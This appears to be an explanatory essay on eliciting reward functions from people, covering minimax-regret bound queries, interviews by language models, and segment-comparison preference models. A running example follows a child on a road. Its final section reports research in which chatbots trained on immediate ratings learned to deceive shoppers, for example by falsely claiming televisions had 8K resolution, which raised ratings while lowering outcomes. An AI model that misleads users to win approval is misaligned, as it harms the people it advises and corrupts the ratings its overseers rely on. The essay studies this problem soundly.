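To choose the policy, they use minimax regret. Let 𝓡 be the set of reward functions that are still possible, and let V(f, r) be the value of following policy f from the start if the reward function is r. Then

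regret(f, r) = max over all policies g of [V(g, r) − V(f, r)]

max regret(f) = max over all r in 𝓡 of regret(f, r)

minimax regret = min over all policies f of max regret(f)

The first line gives the loss from following f instead of the best policy for r. The second finds the reward function that makes this loss largest, and the third finds the policy with the smallest worst-case loss.

If the child goes home, the worst case is a road reward of 1. Staying would then have been worth 10 and going home only 2.8, a loss of 7.2. If he stays, the worst case is a road reward of −2, where staying is worth −20 and going home −0.2, a loss of 19.8. Of the two, going home is the safer choice. (Regan and Boutilier also allow policies that choose at random. If the child stayed with a probability of about 78 per cent at each step, he could lose at most 5.28.)

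The learner can find such a policy by playing a game against an imaginary opponent. The learner proposes a policy, and the opponent picks the possible reward and rival policy for which the rival beats the proposal by the most. The learner adds this pair to a list, finds the policy with the smallest max regret over the list, and proposes that policy next. The game ends when the opponent can't find a pair that gives the proposal more regret than the pairs already listed. If the final policy has a max regret of 0.5, no other policy can beat it by more than 0.5, provided the true reward is in the set of possible rewards.

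### Choosing the question

The learner shrinks the set by asking *bound queries* of the form "is r(s,a) at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the remaining range. Either answer halves the range.

The learner can ask such a question without mentioning a reward value by turning it into a gamble. Suppose the best single step has a reward of 2 and the worst has a reward of −2. A 37.5 per cent chance of the best step and a 62.5 per cent chance of the worst averages −0.5. So instead of asking whether the road's reward is at least −0.5, the learner can ask whether the child would rather have one step on the road for certain or take that gamble. If the road's reward is −1, he takes the gamble, which counts as a "no". But people's caution about risk distorts their answers, as it does with health gambles.

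The learner also has to decide which reward to ask about. Regan and Boutilier's rule gives each state and action the score

Δ(s,a) × max{f(s,a), g(s,a)}

and picks the highest. Δ(s,a) is the width of the remaining range. The other two terms count how often the learner's policy f and the opponent's policy g take action a in state s, with later visits discounted. A reward that neither policy ever collects gets a score of 0, because knowing it could not change the comparison between them.

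Suppose the parents are also unsure about home, whose reward could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5. After discounting, going home visits the road once and home 0.9 times, while staying visits the road 10 times. The road scores 3 × 10 = 30 and home scores 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so the learner asks whether the road's reward is above −0.5, the midpoint of its range. The child truthfully says no, which narrows the range to between −2 and −0.5. Going home is now best for every remaining combination of rewards, so the learner can stop after one question, even though half the uncertainty about the road remains and it has asked nothing about home.

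The problem is harder if the child's true reward for the road is 0.19, just below the point where the best policy changes. To prove that he should go home, the learner would need eight questions, the last of which asks him to distinguish 0.19 from about 0.191. After two questions, though, the range is already −0.5 to 0.25, so going home can lose at most 9 × 0.25 − 1.8 = 0.45 compared with the best policy. A learner willing to accept a loss of 0.5 could stop there.

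### What the tests found

Regan and Boutilier first tried the method on 20 random problems, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 rewards. On average, the learner found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions and a provably optimal one in fewer than 100. Yet 67.8 per cent of the initial uncertainty remained, measured by the total width of the reward ranges. A rival strategy that always asked about the widest range left only 15.6 per cent, but it was slower to find a good policy because it asked about many rewards that did not matter.

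Most rewards got no questions, but a few got as many as eight, which narrows a range to 1/256 of its original width. The agent therefore doesn't have to be precise about most rewards, but may have to be quite precise about the few where precision matters.

In the larger test, which involved sharing computing resources between two servers, regret fell almost to zero after about 200 questions, and the learner asked about only 12 per cent of the 900 rewards. A learner using the older *maximin* rule, which picks the policy with the best worst-case value, asked about 68 per cent of the rewards. Maximin considers only the lowest possible rewards, even when no other policy would do better under them, whereas regret counts only losses that a different policy would have avoided.

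These results support the claim that a learner can ignore most of the reward function, but only for simulated respondents who always answer correctly. In the server problem, even the real respondent would be a computer, which would run a lengthy simulation to calculate how useful a given share of resources is. Asking it fewer questions would therefore save computation, and a program built to report immediate usefulness can be expected to report just that.

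### When the child answers with a value

Suppose the parents ask the same questions of a child who judges the road by where it leads. The road is worth 0.8 to him, so he says yes at −0.5. The range is now −0.5 to 1, and he says yes again at the midpoint, 0.25. Staying on the road is the best policy for every number from 0.25 to 1, so the learner's max regret is zero, and it stops asking and keeps him on the road. The true loss is 0.8 − (−10) = 10.8.

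The guarantee failed because the first answer removed the true reward, −1, from the set. The learner could not have noticed, because each question falls inside the range that the earlier answers left open, so any answer the child gives is consistent with his earlier ones. Asking few questions makes this worse, because the learner never collects the extra answers that might reveal a contradiction.

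The harm is smaller if the child only partly confuses reward with value. If he answers with a figure halfway between the two, −0.1, he says yes at −0.5, no at 0.25, yes at −0.125 and no at 0.0625. The learner then sends him home after four questions instead of one.

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) allows for mistaken answers by giving each type of question a fixed chance of a wrong yes and a wrong no. The learner updates its probabilities after every answer. Each question also carries a penalty, and the learner plans several questions ahead because two answers together may change a decision that neither would change alone.

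This helps with slips but not with conflation. Suppose the learner starts by treating every road reward from −2 to 1 as equally likely and assumes that 10 per cent of answers are wrong. After the child's two yeses, it is about 89 per cent sure that staying is better. If it checks by asking both questions again, the child makes the same mistake and gives the same answers, but the learner treats them as new evidence and becomes about 99 per cent sure.

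### Fewer rewards to ask about

Minimax regret depends on good answers and is also hard to compute. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, made the computation easier by having the opponent consider only policies that are best for at least one possible reward. In their tests, going from 4 to 64 states raised the average number of these policies from about 3 to 11. Going from 2 to 8 unknown numbers in the reward function raised it from 2 to over 6,000, and finding those policies took about 22 hours. The difficulty therefore depends much more on the number of unknowns in the reward than on the number of states.

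This is a strong reason to use additive rewards, which are sums of separate rewards for different features. Regan and Boutilier developed ways of choosing questions about such rewards in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, they applied the idea to a system that helps people with dementia wash their hands. The system can wait, give prompts of increasing intrusiveness, or call a caregiver. Its reward function has four parts: a large reward for finishing, a small reward for moving to the next step without delay, a penalty for delay, and a penalty for prompting. Twelve numbers specify this function, compared with about 3,000 if every combination of state and action had its own reward.

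The learner found the optimal policy after about 60 bound queries, roughly five per number, and 12 queries were enough to cut the worst possible loss to a fifth. These answers were simulated too, and a real caregiver might struggle with the reward for progress. Getting from soaping to rinsing matters mostly because it leads to clean hands, which the reward for finishing already covers. A caregiver who reports how much progress matters overall will make the system count the value of clean hands twice.

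### Asking only for an order

Weng and Zanuttini (2013), in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, assume the learner knows even less, only how the rewards rank and not how large they are. It works out the optimal policy step by step, as a standard planning program would, but tracks how much of each reward a policy collects instead of a total. When it cannot tell from the ranking and earlier answers which of two counts is better, it asks. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* gives the example "r₁ + r₃ ≥ 2r₂?", which asks whether getting the lowest and the third-lowest reward is at least as good as getting the second-lowest twice.

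A ranking from the child can be enough. If he says that the road is worse than the walk being over, and that home is better, then staying on the road means collecting the worst reward forever, so the learner sends him home without asking more. But a child who ranks by value puts the road, at 0.8, above the walk being over, at 0. The learner then has to ask how ten times the road's reward compares with the road's reward plus 0.9 times home's. If the child again uses 0.8 for the road, he compares 8 with 2.6 and prefers to stay.

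*Reducing the Number of Queries* cuts the number of questions by postponing them until they are unavoidable, asking the most informative first, and tolerating small errors early in the calculation. The average number of questions fell from about 189 to 66 in the server problem and from about 170 to 71 in the dementia problem. These figures exclude the questions needed to rank the rewards, since the method assumes the ranking is already known. Sorting ten rewards by comparing them in pairs can take 22 questions or more.

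The paper calls bound queries cognitively difficult and comparisons much easier than stating a reward function, but its tests had no human respondents. The example with three rewards is simple, but in an actual run the counts are discounted averages. A question might compare 3.7 of one reward and 2.2 of another with 5.1 of a third, and people have no obvious way to imagine 3.7 of a reward.

### "And then everything stops"

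The learner could avoid conflation by stating that nothing comes afterwards: "You will spend one minute on the road, and then everything stops. How good is that?"

But people may care about the stopping itself. Suppose the child feels that having everything stop is as bad as a reward of −3. His honest answer is then −1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −3.7. Asking him to choose between the road and a gamble works better, because everything stops either way and the −3 cancels. It no longer cancels if he minds stopping on the road more than stopping at home because he would be safe at home for the night, but then he is considering the future again.

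Another wording includes the future but makes it the same for every option: "You will be home in a minute whatever you choose. Would you rather spend that minute on the road, or take the gamble?" What happens at home then doesn't affect the comparison, and the child has something ordinary to imagine. This wording works much better for a minute on the road than for a degree or a job offer.

Boutilier's gambles do not raise this problem because they concern the outcomes of a single decision, with no later choices. Regan and Boutilier used the same format for sequential decisions without testing whether people can ignore what happens afterwards.

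A learner could check whether each respondent answers with rewards or values by changing only the future. Suppose it asks about −0.5 again and adds that the house is locked, so the child can only stay on the road. The road's reward is still −1, but its value is now −10. A child who answers with rewards says no both times, while one who answers with values switches from yes to no. The change must move the value across −0.5. If the learner opened the park instead, the value would rise from 0.8 to 8, and a child who answers with values would say yes both times.

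Regan and Boutilier suggest asking people to compare whole policies, which would separate value from reward but demand much more thought. To make answering easier, they propose summarizing how often each important event would happen under each policy. *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, gives some theoretical support for asking about policies. It shows that a robot asking its operator to pick the best of several options loses nothing by offering only policies. But this result is about how much the robot would learn from the answer, not how hard the answer would be to give.

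### Interviews by language models

Language models let a learner ask questions in ordinary words and follow up on the answers. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 question people for five minutes and then predict their judgments on new cases. The model invented examples for people to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended questions, such as what hobbies someone enjoyed and why.

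Each of the 388 participants did one of three tasks: saying which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. For comparison, some wrote a short description of their preferences instead of being interviewed, and in the article task others labelled examples. Each method was scored on the probability GPT-4 gave to the answer the person chose, and on how quickly that probability rose during the five minutes. Interviews often did better than descriptions or labels. Participants also said that the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they had not thought of.

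An interviewer can ask why, which isn't possible with a bound query. In an example from Li and colleagues, someone who says they enjoy articles about tennis may follow professional tennis or may want to improve their own serve. In the second case the articles are a means to an end, which a single follow-up question could reveal. The same approach might work for the child on the road, who could be asked, "Would you still like being there if it didn't lead home?"

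But the experiment did not test this, because choosing an article or approving an email address is a single decision with little to plan afterwards. A model could predict such a decision well without separating reward from value. GATE also lacks a guarantee like that of minimax regret. GPT-4 followed an instruction to ask informative questions but did not calculate which answer could change the policy. A learner could combine the two methods, using the regret calculation to choose which reward to ask about and a language model to word the question.

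A later study, *LLMREI* (2025), measured how much an interview can miss. A language model interviewed people about what a piece of software should do, using scenarios with a known set of requirements. The better version of the interviewer fully uncovered up to 61 per cent of them and partly uncovered another 13 per cent. When people talk about their own lives, nobody has such a list, so the learner cannot tell what it has missed.

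*AI and My Values* (2026) scored participants on 19 values, such as security and achievement, using both a standard questionnaire and a language model's inferences from casual conversations. The two sets of scores correlated at about 0.58. When participants saw both results without labels, they chose the questionnaire's as the better description of themselves 75 per cent of the time. The model did worst on values that had never come up in conversation, but it sometimes made better sense of ambiguous ones.

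A general description of someone's values may also be little help in predicting what they will choose when two values conflict. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) tested this on 25 dilemmas with 46 people whom a language model had interviewed for an hour. It concluded, in the words of its subtitle, that "Interviews Elicit Traits, Not Decision Policies". This matters for a reward function because an interviewer may easily learn that a child is sociable, but to predict whether a friend's company would keep him on the road, it has to know whether the company is worth more than 1.2 per step.

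Talking to a language model may even change the preferences the learner wants to measure. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) randomly assigned 200 adults to discuss a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing advice about it, or to read a fixed text by the same models. Participants completed a questionnaire about their values before, during and after this stage. The paper reports that conversation temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns, an effect the design can separate from that of reading a model's advice because the comparison group read such advice too. The models were helping people think about the dilemma and were not trying to find out their values, so a neutral interviewer might have less influence. Even so, a learner that asks people what matters to them right after talking with them may record priorities that fade before it acts.

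## What a comparison between two courses of action reveals

People who cannot put a number on a reward may still know which of two behaviours they prefer. A learner can therefore show them two short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and ask which is better. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli made an early case for such questions in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), arguing that an expert may be unable to demonstrate how a complex robot should move, yet still recognise good movement on sight. Earlier researchers had asked experts to judge runs long enough to show how often a policy visits each state. Wilson's team used short runs from a common starting point, which they considered easier to judge.

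A respondent can compare two segments without a unit, zero point or rating scale. But they may choose a segment because they like what happens in it or because they like what it leads to, so the learner has to decide whether the choice reflects reward or value.

### From choices to numbers

The usual method gives each segment a score and assumes that the respondent chooses A over B with probability

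P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If the scores are equal, the respondent chooses A with a probability of 50 per cent. If A leads by 1, the probability is 73 per cent, and if A leads by 3, it is 95 per cent. This *logistic* rule is a common model of choice in economics and psychology. Under this rule, the respondent's consistency shows how strong the preference is, as mistakes in choosing actions also do.

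The learner starts with a guess at the rewards, works out how probable that guess makes each of the respondent's actual choices, and adjusts the rewards to make those choices more probable. It does this by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the choice that the respondent made. Suppose someone picks A three times out of four. A model that gives A a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69. The loss is lowest, at 0.56, for a model that gives A 75 per cent. A model that gives A 99 per cent has a loss of 1.16, because it gives only 1 per cent to the option that the person picks a quarter of the time.

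None of this settles what the score should be.

### Three ways to score a segment

Take a segment that passes through the states s₀, s₁, … up to s_T, with an action in each state except the last. The three main proposals, with sums running over the actions, are

partial return = Σ r(sₜ,aₜ)

segment regret = Σ [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ,aₜ)]

bootstrapped return = Σ r(sₜ,aₜ) + V(s_T)

The papers mostly leave out discounting, but for the child, each later term shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step.

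Partial return counts only the rewards inside the segment. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised it in 2017, and most later work adopted it. In 2022, Knox and colleagues proposed regret, which adds up how far each action falls short of the best one. V and Q in this model therefore belong to an optimal policy, and the respondent tends to choose the segment with the lower regret. Marklund and Van Roy proposed bootstrapped return, in which V is the return the respondent expects after the segment, whether or not that expectation is correct.

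Knox and colleagues illustrate the weakness of partial return with two cars. One speeds towards a brick wall, and its segment ends just before the crash. The other avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first has the higher partial return, because the scrape lowers the second car's return and the first car's crash falls outside its segment. The researchers suspect that most people would prefer the second.

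If outcomes are deterministic, a segment's regret equals V(s₀) minus its bootstrapped return, where V is again the optimal value. Respondents with correct beliefs will then rank segments from the same starting state identically whether they judge by regret or by bootstrapped return. The rankings can differ when outcomes depend on chance. For example, buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision even if the ticket wins, so a respondent who judges by regret will rate it poorly, while one who judges by partial or bootstrapped return will prefer the winning ticket to no ticket.

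### One step on the road, or one step home

Suppose the park is closed and the learner asks the child to compare staying on the road for one step with going home. Both segments consist of one step taken from the road, so both have a partial return of −1, and a child who judged by partial return would choose at random. Staying has a regret of 1.08 and going home has a regret of 0, so a child who judged by regret would choose home about 75 per cent of the time. The bootstrapped returns are −0.28 for staying and 0.8 for going home. They also differ by 1.08, so they give the same probability.

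Now suppose he wrongly believes the park is open next to the road. The road is worth 8 to him, so staying scores −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, while going home still scores 0.8. He chooses to stay more than 99 per cent of the time, expecting to walk to the park on the next step.

The learner knows that the park is closed but doesn't know that the child thinks it is open. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the learner also knows that home has a reward of 2. It then infers the road's reward from how often the child makes each choice.

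A learner that assumes partial return cannot use the road's reward to explain a preference between the two segments, because that reward counts equally in both. It can fit the choices only by also counting the state each segment ends in. For the child who knows that the park is closed, this requires 0.9 × (2 − R(road)) = 1.08, which gives the road a reward of 0.8. For the mistaken child, it requires 0.9 × (R(road) − 2) = 5.4, which gives a reward of 8. Both numbers are actually the road's value as the child sees it. The confusion of reward with value comes from the learner, since the child never answered a question about reward.

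A learner that assumes regret gets the right answer, −1, from the child with correct beliefs. From the mistaken child, it learns that staying is better than going home by 5.4. Because the park is closed, this could be true only if his reward on the road were 0.8 per step, which would make staying forever worth 8 and going home worth 2.6. The learner therefore records a reward of 0.8 and keeps him on the road.

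A learner that assumes bootstrapped return fits the road's value separately from its reward. From the first comparison it learns only the value, 0.8 or 8. To find the reward, it can ask the child to compare going straight home with staying one step and then going home. Both end at home, so the child's belief about the park makes no difference. Either child scores the two options 0.8 and −0.28 and goes straight home 75 per cent of the time. The learner can match that rate only if the road has a reward of −1.

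| What the learner assumes | Road's reward, inferred from a child with correct beliefs | Road's reward, inferred from a child who thinks the park is open |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0.8 | 8 |
| Regret | −1 | 0.8 |
| Bootstrapped return (with the second comparison) | −1 | −1 |

The other two learners would also get −1 from the second comparison. But if they saw both comparisons from the mistaken child, no reward would fit both, so they would settle on a compromise.

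Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of the first row. Suppose people choose by bootstrapped return, the learner assumes partial return, and each question compares two single steps from the same state. If the questions link all the states, the best-fitting reward is the value plus a constant. In their three-state example, where the program takes about 100 steps to leave its starting state, this learned reward makes it stay permanently in the state with negative reward whenever the goal's reward is above about 1.01. With longer segments, the learner gets a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and Van Roy also point out that Christiano's learned rewards reflected what was likely to happen later, which suggests that real respondents look beyond the end of a segment.

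### Fifty people and a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested this directly by asking people to judge how a delivery van drove on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination gave a reward of 50 and hitting a sheep gave −50, and either one ended the trip. Each move gave −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. A square could also hold a coin worth 1 or a roadblock worth −1.

The researchers recruited participants online and taught them these amounts as dollars. Each participant practised driving the van and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. They could also call the two segments the same or say that they could not tell. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

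Regret predicted these preferences better than partial return did, with a loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Neither measure predicts individual choices well. A model would get a loss of 0.57 by giving every actual choice a probability of about 57 per cent, and 0.62 by giving each about 54 per cent. A further test supports the idea that people look beyond the rewards inside a segment. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment in which the van's position improved more.

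Knox and colleagues then used each model to learn a reward function from the same human preferences and found the best policy for that reward function. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually did slightly better. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. The comparison was not biased against the partial return model. The researchers collected a second round of preferences solely to help it, because with the first round alone it had produced policies worse than driving at random.

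The researchers also designed the map so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most squares. The regret model still performed better, so it can apparently be useful even when respondents don't recognise optimal play exactly. But the researchers had taught participants the reward, so the study shows only how people judge segments when they know what each event is worth. And because the van always went where the driver steered it, the results cannot show whether people were judging the quality of decisions or the outcomes they expected.

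### What unlimited comparisons would settle

Knox and colleagues also prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons are enough to find every optimal policy, even if people make mistakes. This is because a segment has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal, so the segments that nobody ever ranks below another show which actions are best in each state.

They prove that partial return gives no such guarantee, and show three ways it can fail. In the first, people make no mistakes and actions have uncertain outcomes. Suppose a safe option gives a reward of 0, and a risky one is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. People who judge by partial return rank the win first, the safe option second and the loss last, whether the win is 9 or 11, even though the risk is worth taking only if the win is above 10.

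The second failure occurs in tasks that can end early or late. Adding a constant to every reward changes the partial returns of two equally long segments by the same amount, so it cannot change any choice between them. But it can change the best policy, as it did when the child added 3 to both his rewards. This is consistent with the earlier result by Skalse and colleagues that comparisons with the right kind of mistakes determine the reward completely, because their result also allows comparisons between segments of different lengths.

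In the third case, each segment contains only one action, so discounting has no effect on partial return. We therefore cannot infer from the answers how much the respondent cares about the future.

The guarantee for regret covers only the right policy in the environment where people made their judgments, not the right reward. It also assumes that people measure regret correctly, which the child who thinks that the park is open does not do.

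### When a learner takes advantages for rewards

In 2023, Knox and colleagues offered an explanation for why systems built on partial return work as well as they do, even if people judge by regret and partial return is so flawed. Such a system fits a score for each action in each state, and if the choices come from regret, the best-fitting scores are the advantages. The learner could get scores of −1.08 for staying and 0 for going home from the child who goes home 75 per cent of the time. A program can safely use these exact advantages as rewards.

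Only the gap of 1.08 affects how well the scores fit, so 0.42 for staying and 1.5 for going home fit as well as any other pair with that gap. These same scores kept a program on the road when the child added 1.5 to sound encouraging, but here the learner can add the 1.5 itself.

Knox and colleagues suggest including segments that continue after the task has ended, with every step after the end scored 0. This gives the learner a zero point to compare with. In tests on 30 random maps with simulated answers, including these segments brought the highest score in each state closer to the correct value of 0, but not all the way. Subtracting each state's highest score from all the scores in that state works better. In 90 maps, programs that used the adjusted scores as rewards behaved just like programs that picked the highest-scoring action. But Knox and colleagues advise against this adjustment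 in practice, since it could change the best policy if people had judged by partial return.

They find the confusion less harmful than one might expect, whereas Marklund and colleagues find that it can be disastrous. The findings differ largely because one learner scores actions and the other scores states. A learner that scores actions can record that staying on the road is a mistake and leaving it is not. A learner that scores states has to give the road a single number. The number that fits is the road's value, 0.8, which makes the road look like a good place to stay. The same child, going home 75 per cent of the time, can therefore lead to either a harmless or a harmful reward function.

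### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy's main reason for using bootstrapped return is that a respondent may have mistaken beliefs. They support its use with two axioms. The first is that some reward function correctly ranks all the endless futures the respondent might face, including gambles between them. The second is that the respondent has one picture of how things will continue, and prefers one segment to another exactly when they would prefer it with the pictured continuation added to each. The picture can be wrong, but the pictured future must settle into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts.

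Their Alignment Theorem shows that some combination of a reward function and a value function will reproduce all the respondent's choices between segments, and that in any such combination, the reward function ranks endless futures as the respondent does. A learner can therefore keep the reward function and discard the fitted value function, along with the mistaken beliefs it contains.

The child's walk falls outside the theorem because it involves discounting and can end. That is why the learner in the example had to know home's reward in advance. Without that knowledge, the learner would have learned from the second comparison only that home's reward is 12 more than ten times the road's, though that would still be enough to send the child home.

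Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that the robot could not pass through walls, and the other believed that it could leave by one side and reappear on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the learner recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range between the lowest and highest reward. That is about eight times as many preferences as Knox and colleagues collected from their 50 participants, whose map was four times as large.

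Learning is harder partly because it requires a value for every state as well as a reward for every action. On the child's map of sixteen squares, this means learning 96 numbers instead of 80. Large differences in value also make the rewards harder to detect. When Marklund and Van Roy multiplied one person's values by up to eight, learning became much slower.

They found that learning speeds up again if both segments end in the same state, because the value of that state cancels out. Suppose the park is open and has a path to home. The child compares walking home through the park with spending the same extra step on the road. The two routes differ only in that step, so their scores differ by 0.9 × (1 − (−1)) = 1.8, and he chooses the park about 86 per cent of the time. This choice means the same thing under all three models. The comparison is in effect the earlier wording, "You will be home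 in a minute whatever you choose", with segments instead of a gamble. It has the same limits.

Bootstrapped return is also the safest assumption if the learner does not know how people choose. The table gives Marklund and Van Roy's conclusions about whether each learner would find a suitable reward given unlimited data. The middle row applies if the learner knows how the environment works.

| How people choose | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
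|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| By regret | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
| By bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The first row shows that assuming regret is also risky. Suppose a person in a good state can stay there for a slightly negative reward, or move for a reward of 0 to a bad state where every step gives a reward of −1. A respondent who considers only the immediate reward prefers moving. A learner that assumes regret interprets this preference to mean that moving is the best decision, so it moves to the bad state.

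### Which future does the respondent imagine?

The regret and bootstrapped models both require an assumption about what happens after the segment ends. In the regret model, the respondent imagines the best possible continuation. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) argues that this overlooks which policy produced the segment, and measures regret by what that policy would do next. Suppose the child stays on the road for one step. The segment looks the same whether he then goes home or never leaves the road. Staying for one step and then going home falls short of the best plan by 1.08, while never leaving is worth −10 and falls short by 10.8.

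*SP3O* (2026) makes a similar proposal but aims to ask less of respondents. They need to know only how things tend to go under the policy they are watching, not what the best policy is, and they may be able to learn this from the segments. Someone who has watched a child stand on the road for ten steps will probably expect the child to stay there for an eleventh. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) stays closer to the original idea, that people compare what happened with the best they can imagine, and applies it to language models.

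If people do expect each segment to continue as it began, bootstrapped return has a problem too, because its value function gives the road only one value. A respondent would have to value the road at −10 after watching a child loiter and at 0.8 after watching one on his way home. The second axiom rules this out by requiring a single picture of the future. Respondents may also revise their picture as they watch. Someone who believes the robot can pass through walls might change their mind after seeing it hit one, and Marklund and Van Roy suggest allowing for this in later work.

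### Teaching people to answer the right question

A learner could try to get people to choose the way its model assumes, instead of looking for a model that fits how they already choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery van in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for learning rewards from people's judgments.) In each experiment, they tried to move one group towards partial return and another towards regret, and compared both with a group they left alone. The table shows whether the groups' choices moved reliably closer to the intended model.

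| What the researchers did | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each segment's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them on the van, then tested them on a spaceship | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | Yes, but only slightly | No |

Displaying the scores is impractical outside a laboratory, because a learner that could calculate them would already know the reward. Teaching people to calculate the scores is practical but tiring. People who learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a new task reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned partial return, and the researchers think this explains why the training did not change their choices. There was also less room for improvement, because on the spaceship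 task, people with no training in either model already followed regret more closely than people trained in partial return followed partial return.

Following a model more closely did not always produce a better reward function. On the van task, people who learned to judge by partial return made choices that led to worse policies than the untrained group's choices did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the flaw in partial return, which makes some rewards impossible to tell apart no matter how faithfully people apply it.

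Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", the researchers asked one group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The first wording had a small effect on how people chose, and the second had no reliable effect. When the learner assumed the matching model, both still led to good policies more often than the neutral question did.

A further experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. Three groups of ten people each answered a different question: the neutral one, the one about decision-making, or "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The third question was meant to make people judge by results, meaning the rewards in the segment plus any improvement in the van's prospects. It did not reliably do so, but it moved their choices towards regret. A learner that rewords a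 question therefore has to check how the new wording affects people's answers.

Of these questions, the one about immediate outcomes comes closest to asking people for their rewards and telling them to ignore the future. It had a small effect and training had a larger one, which suggests that people can learn to ignore the future. But the participants knew that a coin was worth a dollar and a brick square cost two, so they only had to add up fewer amounts.

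## Training language models on answers given too early

People who rate a chatbot's replies have no list of what each outcome is worth, unlike the people who judged the delivery van, who knew the value of a coin or a sheep. Raters also usually have to judge a reply before it has had any consequences.

A company that trains a language model on human ratings has the model write two replies to the same prompt and asks a person to pick the better one. It uses many such choices to train a *reward model*, a second network that scores replies, with the same logistic rule as for segments. The language model then writes more replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model. In MDP terms, the conversation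 so far is the state and a whole reply is one action, so the rater compares two segments of one action each.

A rater can judge a joke immediately, but someone has to cook a recipe or run code to know how good it is, so an immediate rating of such a reply is a forecast. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, add that the reply itself can distort the forecast. Suppose the park is closed and the child on the road asks two chatbots what to do. One truthfully tells him to go home, which he expects to be worth 0.8. The other tells him that the park is open, so he expects 8 and rates that reply higher. He spends a step on the road, finds the park shut and goes home, which is worth −0.28. By evening he would prefer the honest reply, but training on his earlier rating has already made the false one more likely.

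### Rating before and after the consequences

Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot sees the price and eight features of each of three options, while the user has to ask about them. The user also has a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. The user's utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $500 for a television when the cheapest suitable one costs $400 gets 0.8.

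A larger language model played the users and supplied the ratings, with 10,000 training comparisons in each setting. In one version it compared chatbots right after the conversation, and in the other it first learned whether the purchase met the requirement. With immediate ratings, satisfaction in the shopping task rose during training while utility fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When the ratings came after the outcome, both satisfaction and utility rose.

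The researchers then had 200 people shop with the trained chatbots, half with each kind. Participants questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | Average utility | Regret rate |
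|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People's first ratings of the two chatbots were nearly the same. These ratings correlated with how well people ended up doing when they used the chatbot trained on later ratings, but not reliably when they used the one trained on first ratings. First ratings may therefore look trustworthy while a chatbot is honest, but stop indicating how well people will do as the chatbot is trained on them.

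The chatbot was trained to please a simulated rater, without any human ratings. The study therefore shows that this chatbot misled people, but not how quickly real raters would teach the same habit. It also covers only one imaginary purchase with a single requirement, which the buyer can check quickly.

Few companies can wait years to learn how a customer's career turned out. Liang and colleagues therefore propose simulating the consequences with a language model and showing them to the rater. They argue that even an inaccurate simulation helps, because it does not depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by making false promises. But the chatbot can learn the simulation's mistakes. If the simulation wrongly shows one brand to be reliable, training will favour recommending that brand. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with many stages will need more elaborate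 simulations.

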